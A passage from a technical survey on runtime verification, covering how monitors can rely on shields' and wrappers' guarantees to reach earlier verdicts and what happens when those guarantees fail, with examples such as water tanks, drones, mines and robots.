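The researchers annotated ten specifications based on interviews with engineers at the German Aerospace Center. The specifications had passed tests with log files and simulations, and their authors considered them correct. The solver found problems in five of them. In one case, the monitor calculated how much fuel the aircraft had used instead of how much was left.

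Lola's proofs concern the monitor's calculations. The user supplies the assumptions, and the solver takes them as valid. A wrapper could justify some of them. For example, if a verified wrapper blocked every attempt to land outside the permitted area, the assumption in the aircraft example would have a proof. But this monitor acts as the decision module in an architecture like Simplex, so the wrapper's proof could not rely on the monitor's decisions unless it used induction, as the robot example did.

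If an assumption fails during operation, the proof no longer supports the assertions that depend on that assumption. Baumeister and colleagues therefore translate the annotations into a monitor that always checks the assumptions but checks an assertion only while a recent violation of an assumption could affect it. This monitor took up to 64% less time than one that checks everything at every step when no assumption failed, and up to 34% more when every input violated one.

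### Monitors that rely on other monitors

Henzinger and Saraç show that the assumption can also save memory in *composite monitoring*, where a secondary monitor relies on a primary one. In one version of their example, a system must never start more jobs than it has accepted, or finish more than it has started. A monitor needs two counters, one for each comparison. If a primary monitor checks the first comparison, the secondary monitor can assume it and needs only one counter. In general, an assumption that takes ℓ counters to check can reduce the number a property needs from *k* to *k* − ℓ.

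A wrapper could replace the primary monitor. An edit automaton that suppresses every attempt to start a job the system hasn't accepted would guarantee the first comparison, so the monitor would again need only one counter.

The wrapper's guarantee also covers the future, whereas a primary monitor can only report that it has found no violation so far. That report is enough for the secondary monitor to return "false", since finishing too many jobs violates the property whatever happens to the first comparison. But if the secondary monitor returns "true" because it assumes the first comparison will hold from now on, a later violation can prove that verdict wrong. Henzinger and Saraç leave the case where several monitors supply each other with information to future work. There, the designer would again have to rule out unsound circular reasoning.

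## What can a monitor gain or lose by the assumption?

A guarantee can be safe for a monitor to assume and still be of no use to it. Some guarantees let the monitor reach a verdict earlier, or reach one it could not have reached without the assumption. Others make the property impossible to settle, or fix the verdict before the system starts. The outcome depends on how the guarantee relates to the property.

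### Earlier verdicts

Suppose the hot-water tank has an alarm, and after an alarm the valve must be closed for the next three steps:

□(alarm → (○close ∧ ○○close ∧ ○○○close))

The whole formula can never become true while another alarm is possible, so the monitor should give a separate verdict on each alarm. *Anticipatory Recurrent Monitoring with Uncertainty and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and colleagues) calls this *recurrent monitoring*, in which the monitor evaluates the same property anew at each position of the trace.

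Suppose an alarm sounds at step 0 and each step takes one second. Without an assumption, the monitor can report "true" only at step 3, after three readings of a closed valve. Assuming the shield's rule that each new valve setting lasts at least three seconds can shorten the wait, depending on what the valve was doing when the alarm sounded.

| Valve at the alarm | What it does next | Verdict without the assumption | Verdict with it |
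|---|---|---|---|
| open for some time | closes at step 1 | true at step 3 | true at step 1 |
| has just opened | stays open | false at step 1 | false at step 0 |
| closed for some time | stays closed | true at step 3 | true at step 3 |

In the first row, the valve closes at step 1 and the rule keeps it closed at steps 2 and 3. In the last row, the valve could open at any moment, so the monitor must wait for all three readings. The gain also depends on the numbers. If the property required four closed steps, the rule would cover only the first three, and the monitor would report "true" no earlier than without the rule.

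The environment model can also supply useful information, as the wrapper does in this example. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems*, describe a heater that warms water by 10 to 20 degrees per step until it reaches 100. When the heater is off, the water cools by 10 to 20 degrees per step. A fault, which the monitor can't observe, switches the heater off permanently.

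The property is that the water reaches 100 degrees within seven steps of the command to switch on. If the water is still below 40 degrees after four steps, even the fastest heating can't add the more than 60 degrees needed in the remaining three. The monitor can therefore report "false" three steps before the deadline.

Without a deadline, the property would require that the water eventually reach 100 degrees after each command, and an ordinary monitor could never give a verdict on it. A monitor that assumes the model can give the verdict "false" when the temperature falls from 20 to 10 degrees, because only the fault can make the water cool once heating has begun, and the fault is permanent.

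A monitor can reach early verdicts without a wrapper. A designer who gets them from a shielded system should therefore check whether the environment model alone would give the same verdicts. If it would, the monitor doesn't need to rely on the shield.

An assumption can also make up for missing readings. If the valve has just opened and the next reading is lost, the monitor can infer from the three-second rule that the valve was still open. In an example from Kallwies and colleagues, a later reading fills in an earlier one. The monitor reads two signals, *p* and *q*, and may assume that *q* always follows *p* one step later. At the first step, it can't determine whether *p* is present. At the second step there is no *q*, so *p* must have been absent at the first, and the monitor can confirm the property. Without the assumption, it couldn't even rule out that the property would never hold.

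### Verdicts that were impossible before

The property "every request eventually gets an acknowledgement" was the first example of one that no monitor can settle. Henzinger and Saraç make it monitorable with the assumption that two requests without an acknowledgement between them are never followed by another acknowledgement:

□(req → ○((¬req) W (ack ∨ □¬ack)))

W, "weak until", works like "until" except that the second condition need not ever come true. (The printed formula lacks the ○. Without it, a single request would already rule out all later acknowledgements.)

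Under this assumption, two unanswered requests in a row prove a violation. Every finite trace can continue with two requests, so a verdict is always possible, but it can only be "false". If the system answers every request, the monitor still reports "unknown" forever.

The assumption is a safety property, because an acknowledgement that comes after two unanswered requests breaks it at a definite moment. A wrapper could therefore enforce it by blocking such acknowledgements, but then a server that was only slow would never get another answer through. The wrapper would turn a delay into the violation that the monitor reports, which perhaps nobody wants.

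A quota is a more natural rule for a wrapper. Suppose a property requires every crash to be eventually followed by a restart, and a wrapper allows at most two restarts. A monitor that assumes this limit can report a violation at the first crash after the second restart. Cimatti and colleagues use this kind of assumption in their experiments.

Edit automata can supply assumptions that aren't safety properties. Suppose a program in the automated store must browse at least once and pay for everything it takes. Without an assumption, no finite trace is enough to determine whether the program meets both requirements, because it may always take something and then either pay or not. If an edit automaton enforces the payment policy, the monitor for its output can report "true" as soon as the program browses. Another example by Henzinger and Saraç follows the same pattern, with the assumption being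 the half of the property that a monitor can't check.

*Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) extends the idea to properties that compare several executions. One example is a confidentiality policy that requires every execution to have a different one in which an event *a* occurs at the same steps. A monitor with no information about the system can never reach a verdict on this policy, because a matching execution may exist that it hasn't observed yet. Stucki and colleagues therefore consider only the executions that the system can produce. This can make a verdict possible, but the monitor then has to analyse the system during the run, and no program can do that with full precision for every system. Their monitor uses an approximate analysis and sometimes returns "unknown".

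A wrapper could help a monitor detect violations of such a property. If the wrapper's guarantee excludes every possible match for an execution that the monitor has seen, the monitor can report a violation. But the monitor can't use the guarantee to report that a match exists, because the guarantee never establishes that a particular execution can occur, and the controller inside the wrapper may never produce a match.

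### Saving counters

An assumption can also save memory. For example, the monitor for jobs needed one counter instead of two under the assumption that the system never starts more jobs than it has accepted.

Henzinger and Saraç generalise this example. Their property *P*ₖ concerns *k* + 1 types of event, numbered from 0 to *k*, and requires that, at every point, type *i* has occurred no more often than type *i* + 1. A monitor needs *k* counters for the *k* comparisons. If it may assume that the first ℓ comparisons hold, *k* − ℓ counters are enough to check the rest. They prove that for every *k* and every ℓ from 1 to *k*, there is a safety property that a monitor can check with *k* counters but not with *k* − 1, and for which *k* − ℓ are enough under a suitable assumption.

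Checking that assumption takes ℓ counters, so a wrapper that enforces it may have to do the counting that the monitor avoids. To block the start of jobs that the system hasn't accepted, the wrapper must track how many accepted jobs are waiting. An edit automaton with infinitely many states can do this, but a standard shield has finitely many states and can do it only if that number has a limit.

The total memory may therefore stay the same. The assumption saves memory overall if the wrapper already needs the count for its own work, if several monitors rely on the same wrapper, or if the equipment makes the violation physically impossible.

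### What experiments have measured

Cimatti and colleagues tested the quota assumption, under which a signal *s* appears in at most two separate periods, on 55 specification patterns that cover a wide range of practical requirements. For each pattern, they generated one monitor with the assumption and one without, then ran both on 500 random traces of 50 states each, all of which satisfied the assumption.

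The assumption made eight more patterns monitorable. For fifteen patterns, including those eight, the monitor with the assumption sometimes reached a verdict earlier. It did so in more than 50 of the 500 traces for only five patterns, none of which were among the eight. The experiment showed no gain for the remaining forty patterns.

Cimatti and colleagues concede that the quota may look artificial, so they also modelled a factory line. A belt carries bottles past two filling stations to a third position, where every bottle must contain both ingredients. A fault that the monitor can't observe may prevent a filling. Given a model of the line, the monitor can deduce that a bottle that misses an ingredient will never get it. In one trace, the fault occurred at state 4. The monitor with the model reported the violation at state 6, and the one without it did so only at state 10, when the bottle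 reached the end. With the early verdict, the factory could remove the bottle before wasting the second ingredient on it.

They found this trace with a model checker by asking whether one monitor could ever have a verdict while the other had none. A designer can ask the same question about a wrapper before deployment. If the answer is no, the wrapper's guarantee won't make any verdict come earlier.

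The extended version of the 2024 study *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* gives clearer numbers. It considers a sequence of ten events, each occurring 50 to 100 time units after the previous one. The property is that whenever the first event occurs, the tenth follows within 675 units. The table shows when the verdicts came in 1,000 random runs.

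| Verdict reached at | Runs without the assumption | Runs with the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| sixth event | 0 | 1 |
| seventh event | 0 | 32 |
| eighth event | 0 | 171 |
| ninth event | 33 | 318 |
| tenth event | 457 | 478 |
| none by the tenth event | 510 | 0 |

With the assumption, the monitor reached a verdict before the last event in 522 runs, compared with 33 without it. When the ninth event arrives, one gap of 50 to 100 units remains. If at most 575 units have passed, the tenth event must be on time, and if more than 625 have passed, it must be late. Without the assumption, the monitor can report an early verdict only if the deadline of 675 has already passed. It also can't report "true" when the tenth event is on time, because the sequence might start again and miss the deadline, so 510 runs ended without a verdict. Under the assumption, the sequence occurs only once.

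In a second test the property was "no fault ever occurs". The monitor couldn't observe faults, so it could never have detected one without the assumption. It observed only when a conveyor belt started, stopped and moved, and each of these times was uncertain by two units. A task normally takes 8 to 10 units, but with a fault it takes 7 to 9. If the times were exact, a stop after 7.5 units would reveal a fault, whereas one after 8.5 units would fit both cases. With uncertain times, the monitor had to combine evidence from several tasks. In 93 of 1,000 simulated runs with a faulty belt, it detected the fault after only two observations, while the slowest detection took 77 observations.

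The third test measured how much a large assumption slows the monitor. Several jobs compete for two resources, and the model has to represent every combination of their states. With two jobs, the model had 14 states, and the monitor took at most 0.1 milliseconds to reach a verdict after an observation. With nine jobs, it had 14,336 states, and the longest response took about 1.3 seconds. If an assumption brings a verdict forward by one second but delays the monitor's answer by 1.3 seconds, the user gains nothing. Details that don't affect the verdict are therefore worth removing from the wrapper's model.

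In the random and simulated runs, the traces satisfied the assumption by construction, and none of the assumptions came from a wrapper. The results therefore show how much a correct assumption can help a monitor, but not how often a real wrapper's guarantee would help.

### How a stronger assumption can make a property unmonitorable

Adding to an assumption never turns a "true" or "false" into "unknown". It can nevertheless destroy monitorability, as Henzinger and Saraç show with the property "never *a*, and from some point on always *c*":

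□¬a ∧ ◇□c

For the warehouse robot, the property could be that it never enters the walkway and eventually stays at its dock for good. Without an assumption, this property is monitorable, because after any trace without a violation, the robot could still enter the walkway and permanently violate the property.

Now suppose a shield guarantees that the robot never enters the walkway. The property then depends only on whether the robot eventually stays at its dock for good. A monitor can't determine this from any finite trace, because a docked robot may leave again and an absent one may return and stay. Only an *a* would have allowed the monitor to reach a verdict, and the shield prevents it from occurring.

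This doesn't contradict the fact that a stronger assumption preserves conclusive verdicts, because a monitor without the assumption would also report "unknown" forever on every trace that the shielded robot can produce. The assumption shows that no monitor can check the part of the property still in doubt, so the designer needs a deadline for docking or some other evidence.

The same loss can occur with the request property. To avoid blocking late acknowledgements, a designer might hold back each new request until the previous one has been acknowledged. Two unanswered requests then never occur in a row, so Henzinger and Saraç's assumption holds. But only such a pair would have let the monitor reach a verdict. A waiting request may be acknowledged at the next step or never, so the monitor can determine no more than it could without a wrapper. The property remains formally monitorable under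 the original assumption, but only because that assumption includes traces that the wrapper never lets through.

A property can also be monitorable under each of two assumptions but not under both together. In a simplified version of an example by Henzinger and Saraç, the robot must never enter the walkway, never unlock its arm while moving, and eventually stay at its dock for good. If a wrapper guarantees only one of the first two requirements, a violation of the other could still show that the property is false. If wrappers guarantee both, only the dock requirement remains, and the property is no longer monitorable.

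Knowing only that one of two assumptions holds can be just as harmful. Suppose a fleet contains two versions of a robot. After a certain signal, the first version returns to its dock infinitely often, while the second eventually stops returning. The signal therefore settles the property "the robot returns to its dock infinitely often" as true for the first version and false for the second. Without information about which version it is watching, a monitor can never reach a verdict, because any finite number of visits to the dock is consistent with both. Henzinger and Saraç prove that the property remains monitorable if no trace that settles it one way under one assumption can lead to the opposite verdict under the other.

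Two safety assumptions can't leave a monitor in this position. A safety assumption contains every infinite trace whose finite prefixes it allows. If both assumptions allowed the same finite continuations from some point on, they would also allow the same infinite ones, and the same traces can't all satisfy the property and all violate it. So some further observation must be possible under only one of the assumptions, and if it occurs, only that assumption's verdict remains.

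### Properties that stay monitorable

Henzinger and Saraç also identify properties that stay monitorable when the assumption is strengthened. A property is *safe relative to* an assumption *A* if every trace in *A* that violates it has a finite prefix whose continuations in *A* all violate it. It is *co-safe relative to A* if the same holds with "satisfies" in place of "violates". Properties of either kind, and combinations of them with "and", "or" and "not", are monitorable under *A* and under every stronger assumption.

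An ordinary safety property such as "never on the walkway" is safe relative to every assumption, so it's always protected. The request property isn't safe relative to the assumption about two unanswered requests. A trace with one request and no further events of interest violates it, but no prefix proves the violation, since the acknowledgement could still come. This is why holding back the second request could do so much damage.

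The designer could get the protection by assuming instead that once a request has waited ten steps, no acknowledgement ever comes again. A wait of ten steps then proves a violation, so the request property is safe relative to this rule and stays monitorable whatever else the designer assumes. A wrapper could enforce the rule by closing the connection after ten steps. But under this rule the request property is equivalent to "every request gets an acknowledgement within ten steps". The designer has again replaced a liveness property with a deadline, which again means blocking late acknowledgements.

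### Verdicts that the guarantee already implies

A property can stay monitorable even when monitoring it gives the user no information. This happens whenever the guarantee that the monitor assumes implies the property. For example, a monitor that assumes the tank's shield works will report at once that the tank never overflows, without testing either the tank or the shield. The same happens in the counter theorem when ℓ = *k*, where the monitor needs no counters because the assumption is the property itself.

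The overlap can be harder to see. The braking guarantee of the Simplex architecture implies that a vehicle never exceeds 5 m/s within 2 m of an obstacle, although this rule looks like a separate requirement. In the test with ten events, the last event always comes between 450 and 900 units after the first. With a deadline of 900, the verdict would have been "true" at time 0, and with any deadline below 450, it would have been "false". The deadline of 675 lies halfway between these bounds, where the outcome was hardest to predict.

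A monitor in this situation can still change its verdict to ×. Cimatti and colleagues point out that if the property is "true", their monitor checks whether the system conforms to its model. A monitor for an implied property does the same. This check may be useful, as long as nobody mistakes it for a check of the property.

A designer can find such cases before deployment by computing the monitor's verdict on the empty trace. If it is already "true" or "false", the guarantee determines it regardless of what the monitor observes. To check the tank for overflow, the monitor should leave out the shield's guarantee and assume at most the environment model. If the guarantee implies part of a property, as with the store's payment policy, the monitor tests only the remaining part, and its report should make that clear.

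### General constructions and what shields can enforce

Henzinger and Saraç give three general methods for constructing an assumption that makes a property monitorable. The first starts with all traces and removes those that violate the property but have no finite prefix that proves the violation. Every remaining violation has such a prefix, so the property is safe relative to the remaining traces. The second removes the traces that satisfy the property but have no finite prefix that proves they do, which makes the property co-safe relative to the remaining traces. The third removes, roughly, the traces that reach a point after which no continuation can settle the property.

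The first two constructions yield liveness assumptions and the third yields a co-safety assumption, whereas a standard shield enforces safety properties. Only an assumption that allows every trace is both a safety and a liveness property, so a shield can't enforce either of the first two assumptions exactly unless that assumption allows every trace. A stronger guarantee is enough, however. If a shield allows only traces that the first construction keeps, the property is also safe relative to the shield's guarantee.

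For some properties, though, the constructions give no useful assumption. Henzinger and Saraç show this for "infinitely often *a*", and it also holds for the request property. The first construction keeps only the traces that satisfy the property, so the verdict is "true" from the start. The second keeps only the traces that violate it, and the third keeps none. Henzinger and Saraç's handwritten assumption about two unanswered requests, which is a safety property, leaves the outcome open and still allows a verdict.

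The third construction works better on another of their examples. The property requires that the system reboot at some point, and that either every request eventually gets an acknowledgement or a request comes before the first acknowledgement. The construction yields the assumption that a request comes before the first acknowledgement. The second requirement then always holds, so the monitor only has to wait for a reboot.

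A shield can guarantee that no acknowledgement comes before the first request by suppressing acknowledgements until a request arrives. It can't guarantee that a request ever comes, but the weaker assumption works just as well. If no request comes, the second half of the property still holds, because it is trivially true that every request gets an acknowledgement.

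## What happens to the verdicts when the guarantee fails?

A verdict that relies on a wrapper's guarantee is certain to be right only while the guarantee holds, which requires the environment to follow its model. Once the environment departs from the model, the observations may contradict the monitor's assumption, and the monitor then reports out-of-model (×). If the observations remain consistent with the assumption, the monitor continues as before and may give a wrong verdict without warning.

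### One overflow and two monitors

The shield for the hot-water tank lets the valve open at 93 litres because, with an inflow of at most 2 litres per second, the level can't rise above 99 in the three seconds before the valve may close again. Suppose the water company raises the pressure and the true inflow becomes 3 litres per second. If nobody draws water in those three seconds, the tank would need to hold 93 + 3 × 3 = 102 litres, so it overflows.

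Two monitors check the property "the valve is open for three readings in a row at some point, and the tank never overflows". Both assume the shield's guarantee and the environment model, but only one reads the tank's level.

| Seconds after opening | Water in litres | Monitor that reads valve and level | Monitor that reads only the valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93 | true | true |
| 1 | 96 | × | true |
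| 2 | 99 | × | true |
| 3 | 102 (overflow) | × | true |

Both monitors report "true" when the valve opens, because the three-second rule implies the three readings and the shield's guarantee excludes an overflow. A second later, the level has risen by 3 litres, which the model doesn't allow, so the monitor that reads the level changes its verdict to × more than a second before the tank is full. The other monitor has read "closed, open, open, open", the same readings it would get with a normal inflow, so it still reports "true" while the tank overflows.

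How early the monitor outputs × depends on what the assumption includes. If the designer had assumed only the specification, without the environment model, the monitor would not have output × until the overflow, because levels of 96 and 99 litres satisfy the specification.

A less precise sensor also delays the ×. A gauge that rounds to the nearest 5 litres shows 95, 95 and 100 in the first three rows. Under the model, the level two seconds after opening is at most 97, which the gauge would show as 95. The reading of 100 therefore contradicts the assumption, but it comes only a third of a second before the overflow.

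### When a failure stays hidden

Suppose the inflow is 3 litres per second while someone draws 1 litre per second. The level rises by 2 litres per second, just as it would with an inflow of 2 and no outflow, so neither monitor can detect the departure. But the verdict is right here, because the level stops at 99 and both the valve and the level behave as the assumption allows. A verdict can be wrong only if the trace itself lies outside the assumption, whatever the trace's physical cause.

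If the assumption is a safety property and the monitor reads the whole trace, the monitor will report × on every trace that violates the assumption, though perhaps too late. A failure can stay hidden forever if the monitor reads only part of the trace, as with the valve, or if the assumption isn't a safety property. For example, no finite trace can contradict the assumption that someone eventually draws water.

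*Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* gives an example in which a monitor needs an assumption because it can't observe an event, and for the same reason can't detect when the assumption is false. The property requires an event *a* in the first ten time units and no event *b* in the first twenty. The monitor can't observe *b*, but it may assume that *b* doesn't occur in the first time unit or within ten units after an *a*. It observes an *a* at time 0, another between times 6 and 7, and a third between times 15 and 16. Under the assumption, these observations rule out *b* until at least time 25, so the monitor can report "true" at time 16. Without the assumption, it could never confirm the property. But if the assumption is false and *b* occurs at time 12, none of the monitor's observations will reveal it.

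### Monitoring the environment model

A separate monitor can check whether the environment follows the model. In *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification*, Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues do this for drones that follow plans computed from a logical specification. Such a plan is guaranteed to succeed if certain assumptions hold. If they don't, the guarantee is still true as a conditional statement, but the user may believe that a failed mission succeeded. Gorostiaga and colleagues call this a *silent mission failure*.

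In one mission, a drone searches an area by taking pictures, and the plan assumes that each picture covers its whole zone. The monitor can't check this directly, so it checks the stronger condition that the drone is close to its target and tilted by no more than about 3 degrees while the camera captures each picture. A violation identifies a picture that someone should examine, although the picture may still cover its whole zone.

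A monitor can also predict a violation. In a simulated patrol flight, Gorostiaga and colleagues gradually strengthened the wind while a monitor simulated the drone's path ahead. When the predicted distance from the target rose above 100 metres, the system recalculated the trajectory until the drone could reach the target. Later the wind became too strong, and the drone returned to its launch point.

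For the tank, a flow meter on the inflow pipe would show 3 litres per second as soon as the valve opened, even if someone was drawing water. A pressure gauge in front of the valve could give a warning before the valve opened, while the shield could still keep it closed. If the valve-only monitor received either warning, it could withdraw its verdict.

This remedy needs a sensor for every quantity in the model that could go wrong, and it covers only the assumptions somebody has written down. Gorostiaga and colleagues point out that a plan also relies on implicit assumptions, such as that reaching the goal in the simplified model means reaching it in the real world.

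### A departure signal from the shield

The shield can provide a warning without an extra sensor because it already tracks the state of the model automaton. Alshiekh and colleagues note that if the automaton reaches its error state, the model is wrong. Their design doesn't export this information, but a single bit would be enough to do so. In the overflow example, the valve-only monitor would receive the signal one second after the valve opened and could then report ×.

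The signal is only as reliable as the shield's own observations. If the level sensor is stuck at 50 litres, the shield may not detect a departure, and the monitor will keep reporting "true".

The signal also doesn't prevent the overflow. After a departure, the shield permits every action, so the agent may close the valve early, which would keep the level at 96 litres, or leave it open. The signal should therefore also trigger a fallback that closes the valve.

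### What to do with earlier verdicts

Someone may already have acted on a "true" verdict by the time the monitor outputs ×. *Exploiting Assumptions* proves that a × verdict is permanent, so the monitor gives no further information about the property. The × also doesn't show which earlier verdicts were wrong.

A second monitor that runs without the assumption helps with both problems. It can still reach verdicts after the departure. For example, if it reads the tank's level, it will report "false" when the tank overflows. It also shows which earlier verdicts did not depend on the assumption.

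Suppose the valve must stay closed for three steps after every alarm. An alarm sounds at step 0, and the open valve closes at step 1. The monitor with the assumption reports "true" at step 1, while the monitor without it reports "true" at step 3. If the × comes at step 10, the early verdict stands, because the readings at steps 1 to 3 have confirmed it. If the × comes at step 2, the early verdict is no longer justified, and the user has to wait for the reading at step 3.

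When the × comes, the system should keep the verdicts that the second monitor has confirmed, withdraw the others and inform anyone who acted on them. The withdrawn verdicts should include any unconfirmed ones from before the first suspicious reading, since the departure may have begun earlier. For example, the inflow may have been 3 litres per second for a week, hidden by people drawing water.

However, a second monitor with the same sensors can't reveal a hidden failure. The first monitor's stronger assumption can change "false" only to ×, so whenever the second reports "false", the first reports "false" or ×, never a wrong "true". Detecting a hidden failure requires an additional source of information, such as the flow meter.

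Restarting the monitor after an × makes sense only if the cause of the departure is gone and the shield restarts too. Otherwise the monitor would again rely on a guarantee that the shield no longer enforces.

### A shield that repairs its specification

A shield can adapt to a departure instead of giving up its protection. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that changes its specification and environment model during the run. GR(1) is a fragment of LTL whose specifications have the form "if these assumptions hold, then these guarantees hold". Computing a shield is much faster for GR(1) than for LTL in general.

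Their first example is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. The specification has two guarantees:

□(high water → ○pump)
□(methane → ○¬pump)

The second is necessary because running the pump in methane could cause an explosion. The environment model also has two parts: the water is no longer high after two consecutive steps of pumping, and methane and high water never occur together.

If they do occur together, the guarantees require the pump to be both on and off at the next step, and the shield has no action left to permit. A component that checks the environment detects the violation and pauses the agent, and the repair begins:

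1. A learning program weakens the environment model until it allows what has just happened. Here it drops the rule that methane and high water never coincide.
2. A synthesis tool checks whether a shield can still enforce both guarantees under the weaker model. In the mine it can't.
3. The tool produces a strategy by which the environment can force a violation, and the learning program uses it to find a weaker guarantee. It may have to repeat this step several times.
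4. The tool computes a new shield.

In the mine, the repair could weaken either guarantee. Because pumping in methane is so dangerous, it weakens the guarantee that the pump starts whenever the water is high. The new guarantee is that the pump starts when the water is high and there is no methane.

Georgescu and colleagues trained agents in a simulated mine where methane and high water never occurred together, then tested them in one where both could occur at once. The table shows how many episodes satisfied the repaired guarantees. The rewards are negative because they consist of costs and penalties, so a value closer to zero is better.

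| Controller | Success in training | Success in the test | Average reward in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without a shield | 0% | 0% | −672 |
| Agent with the original shield | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Agent with the adaptive shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |
| Fixed controller computed from the repaired specification | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |

When the guarantees conflicted, the original shield in this comparison let every action through. The adaptive shield achieved full compliance with almost no loss of reward, and did much better than the fixed controller. But no controller could have satisfied the original guarantees when methane and high water coincided, so "full compliance" here means compliance with the weaker specification.

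The second example is the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine rescues divers and must not run out of oxygen. The model assumes that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step under water. In the test, the submarine used two per step once the supply fell to 48 units. The repair kept the oxygen guarantee but gave up the requirement to keep rescuing divers at the two deepest of four levels.

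With the adaptive shield, the submarine never ran out of oxygen in the tests, whereas the original shield failed in every episode. The adaptive shield's average score was 59, compared with 76 for a shield computed in advance from the repaired specification, but the results varied so much that the difference may be due to chance. Two methods that train the agent to respect the constraint without a shield were just as safe but scored 20 and 22.

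The designers had partly anticipated the change in *Seaquest*. The full specification already contained a rule for consumption at two units per step and an assumption that this faster rate never begins, so the repair only had to remove that assumption. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the shield could have inferred an unknown consumption rate by itself.

Both examples use simulated environments, which can pause until the repair finishes, while the water in a real mine would keep rising. Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that the repair loop can become a bottleneck if the specification is large or repairs are frequent.

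Some violations never trigger a repair. In an extended version of the mine example, high water must always go down eventually, which is possible only if the mine is free of methane for two consecutive steps infinitely often. No finite trace can violate this assumption, so the most the checker can do is warn when the mine has had no methane-free period for a long time.

### What a repair does to the monitor

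Georgescu and colleagues prove that a repair never strengthens the environment model or the guarantees. The repaired system can therefore produce every trace that was possible before, and usually more. If a monitor built on the old guarantee excludes some of the new traces, its verdicts are no longer reliable.

Suppose a monitor in the mine checks whether the pump runs at least once during a shift, but reads only the water sensor. Under the original guarantee, it can report "true" as soon as the water is high, because the pump must start at the next step. After the repair, the pump stays off if there is methane. If the monitor still uses the old guarantee, it can report "true" for a shift in which the pump never runs, and its water readings won't reveal the error.

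A repair can cause this problem even if it preserves the most important guarantee. If a tank with an inflow of 3 litres per second reaches 96 litres one second after the valve opened, no repair can both prevent an overflow and keep the three-second rule. A sensible repair would give up the rule, which only protects the valve from wear, but the monitor that predicts three open readings depends on that rule.

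If the repair changes only the environment model, a monitor that assumed just the guarantees can continue unchanged. A monitor that also assumed the old model can do so only if its assumption already includes the new traces.

The shield should therefore report every repair, and the monitor should stop using the old assumption until someone rebuilds it from the new specification. The adaptive shield already produces a readable record of the assumptions and guarantees it changes, which could serve this purpose. The new assumption will be weaker, so some verdicts that used to come early may come later or not at all.

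### Guarantees with a probability or a horizon

A shield with a risk budget keeps the probability of a failure during a run below a limit ε. If the monitor's assumption includes the traces in which the shield fails, the monitor's verdicts are certain, but the monitor gains little from the guarantee. If the designer leaves those traces out, the monitor can reach verdicts as early as it could under an absolute guarantee. The probability that a run leads to a wrong verdict is then at most ε, provided the model's probabilities are correct.

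This limit applies to all runs together, and the failure rate among runs that receive a particular verdict may be much higher. Suppose ε is 1%, and a monitor checks the property "the drone turns for home at some point and never collides". It reports "true" when the drone turns for home, which happens in 50 of 1,000 flights. The limit allows about ten collisions in those 1,000 flights. If the drone turns for home only in strong wind, when collisions are also most likely, all ten could be among the 50 flights, and a fifth of the "true" verdicts would be wrong.

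The limit must also cover the whole run. In the four-step example from Könighofer and colleagues, a 10% limit on each decision allowed a total risk of 34%, so the verdict should be reported with the 34% figure. They add that a shield can change its threshold while the agent learns, in which case a figure calculated for the old threshold no longer applies.

Many probabilistic shields also look only a limited number of steps ahead. In one demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a delivery drone's shield considers the next 20 steps. Such a shield can support a verdict on "no collision within 20 steps" but not on "no collision ever". A 200-step flight contains ten 20-step periods. If each had an independent 5% risk of collision, the risk for the whole flight would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

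An × is harder to interpret under a probabilistic guarantee. If a drone collides, the shield's model may be wrong, or the collision may be one of the failures that the limit allows. A wrong probability may also never lead to an ×. In the demonstration, the wind displaces the drone with a probability of 5% at each step. If the true probability were 20%, every flight would still be possible under the model, so no single flight could contradict it. Only the frequency of displacements can reveal the error. The model predicts about 50 displacements in 1,000 steps, so a count of 200 would be strong evidence against it.

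### Lost and corrupted readings

The monitor can also give a wrong verdict when the environment and the shield behave as they should, because readings can be lost or altered on their way to it. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) mentions that messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order and that lost data from drones can produce false readings. Its logic describes four basic errors, which can repeat and combine: a reading disappears, arrives twice, changes into a different reading, or swaps places with its neighbour.

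The table applies the four errors to a monitor that assumes the three-second rule for the valve.

| Error | Readings sent | Readings received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| two readings disappear | closed, open, open, open, closed | closed, open, closed | × although the valve obeyed the rule |
| two extra copies arrive | closed, open, closed | closed, open, open, open, closed | no × although the valve broke the rule |
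| one reading changes | closed, closed, closed | closed, open, closed | × although the valve never moved |
| two readings swap places | closed, open, open, open, closed | closed, open, open, closed, open | × although the valve obeyed the rule |

Noise can therefore cause a false alarm or hide a real failure, and an × doesn't show whether the valve or the channel is at fault.

Ferguson and colleagues ask which properties are immune to a given kind of error, and for which a monitor is trustworthy despite it. For example, extra copies of a reading don't affect "the valve opens at some point", but they can make a monitor wrongly output "true" for "the valve is open for three readings in a row".

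For a property that isn't immune, the monitor can check every sequence of readings that the channel could have turned into the one it received. If up to two readings may disappear, "closed, open, closed" is no longer a contradiction, because two open readings may be missing. This avoids the false alarm in the first row of the table, but the monitor will also fail to report × when the valve actually closes after one second.

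Numbering the readings solves this problem. If two numbers are missing between "open" and "closed", the valve may have obeyed the rule, but if the numbers are consecutive, it has broken the rule.

Uncertainty about when events occurred also weakens verdicts. In the example with the unobservable event *b*, the monitor could report "true" because each observation of *a* came at most ten time units after the previous one. If its input showed only that the third *a* came between times 16 and 18, the gap could be as long as 12 units. An event *b* at time 17 would then be possible, and the verdict would be "unknown".

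If the shield sends a message only when the environment departs from the model, that message can be lost in the same way, leaving the monitor with a false assumption. It is safer for the shield to confirm at every step that the model still holds, so that the monitor can stop relying on the assumption when a confirmation is missing.

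## What must be trusted once a monitor relies on a wrapper?

Once a monitor assumes a wrapper's guarantee, a bug in the wrapper can make the monitor's verdicts wrong even if the monitor has no bugs. The *trusted computing base* of a claim is the set of components whose failure could make the claim false. For the claim "this verdict is correct", the assumption adds the wrapper and everything the wrapper's proof depends on to that set. Engineers can remove some of these components from the set by checking them or proving them correct, but others, such as the sensors, must still be trusted.

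### Where the term comes from

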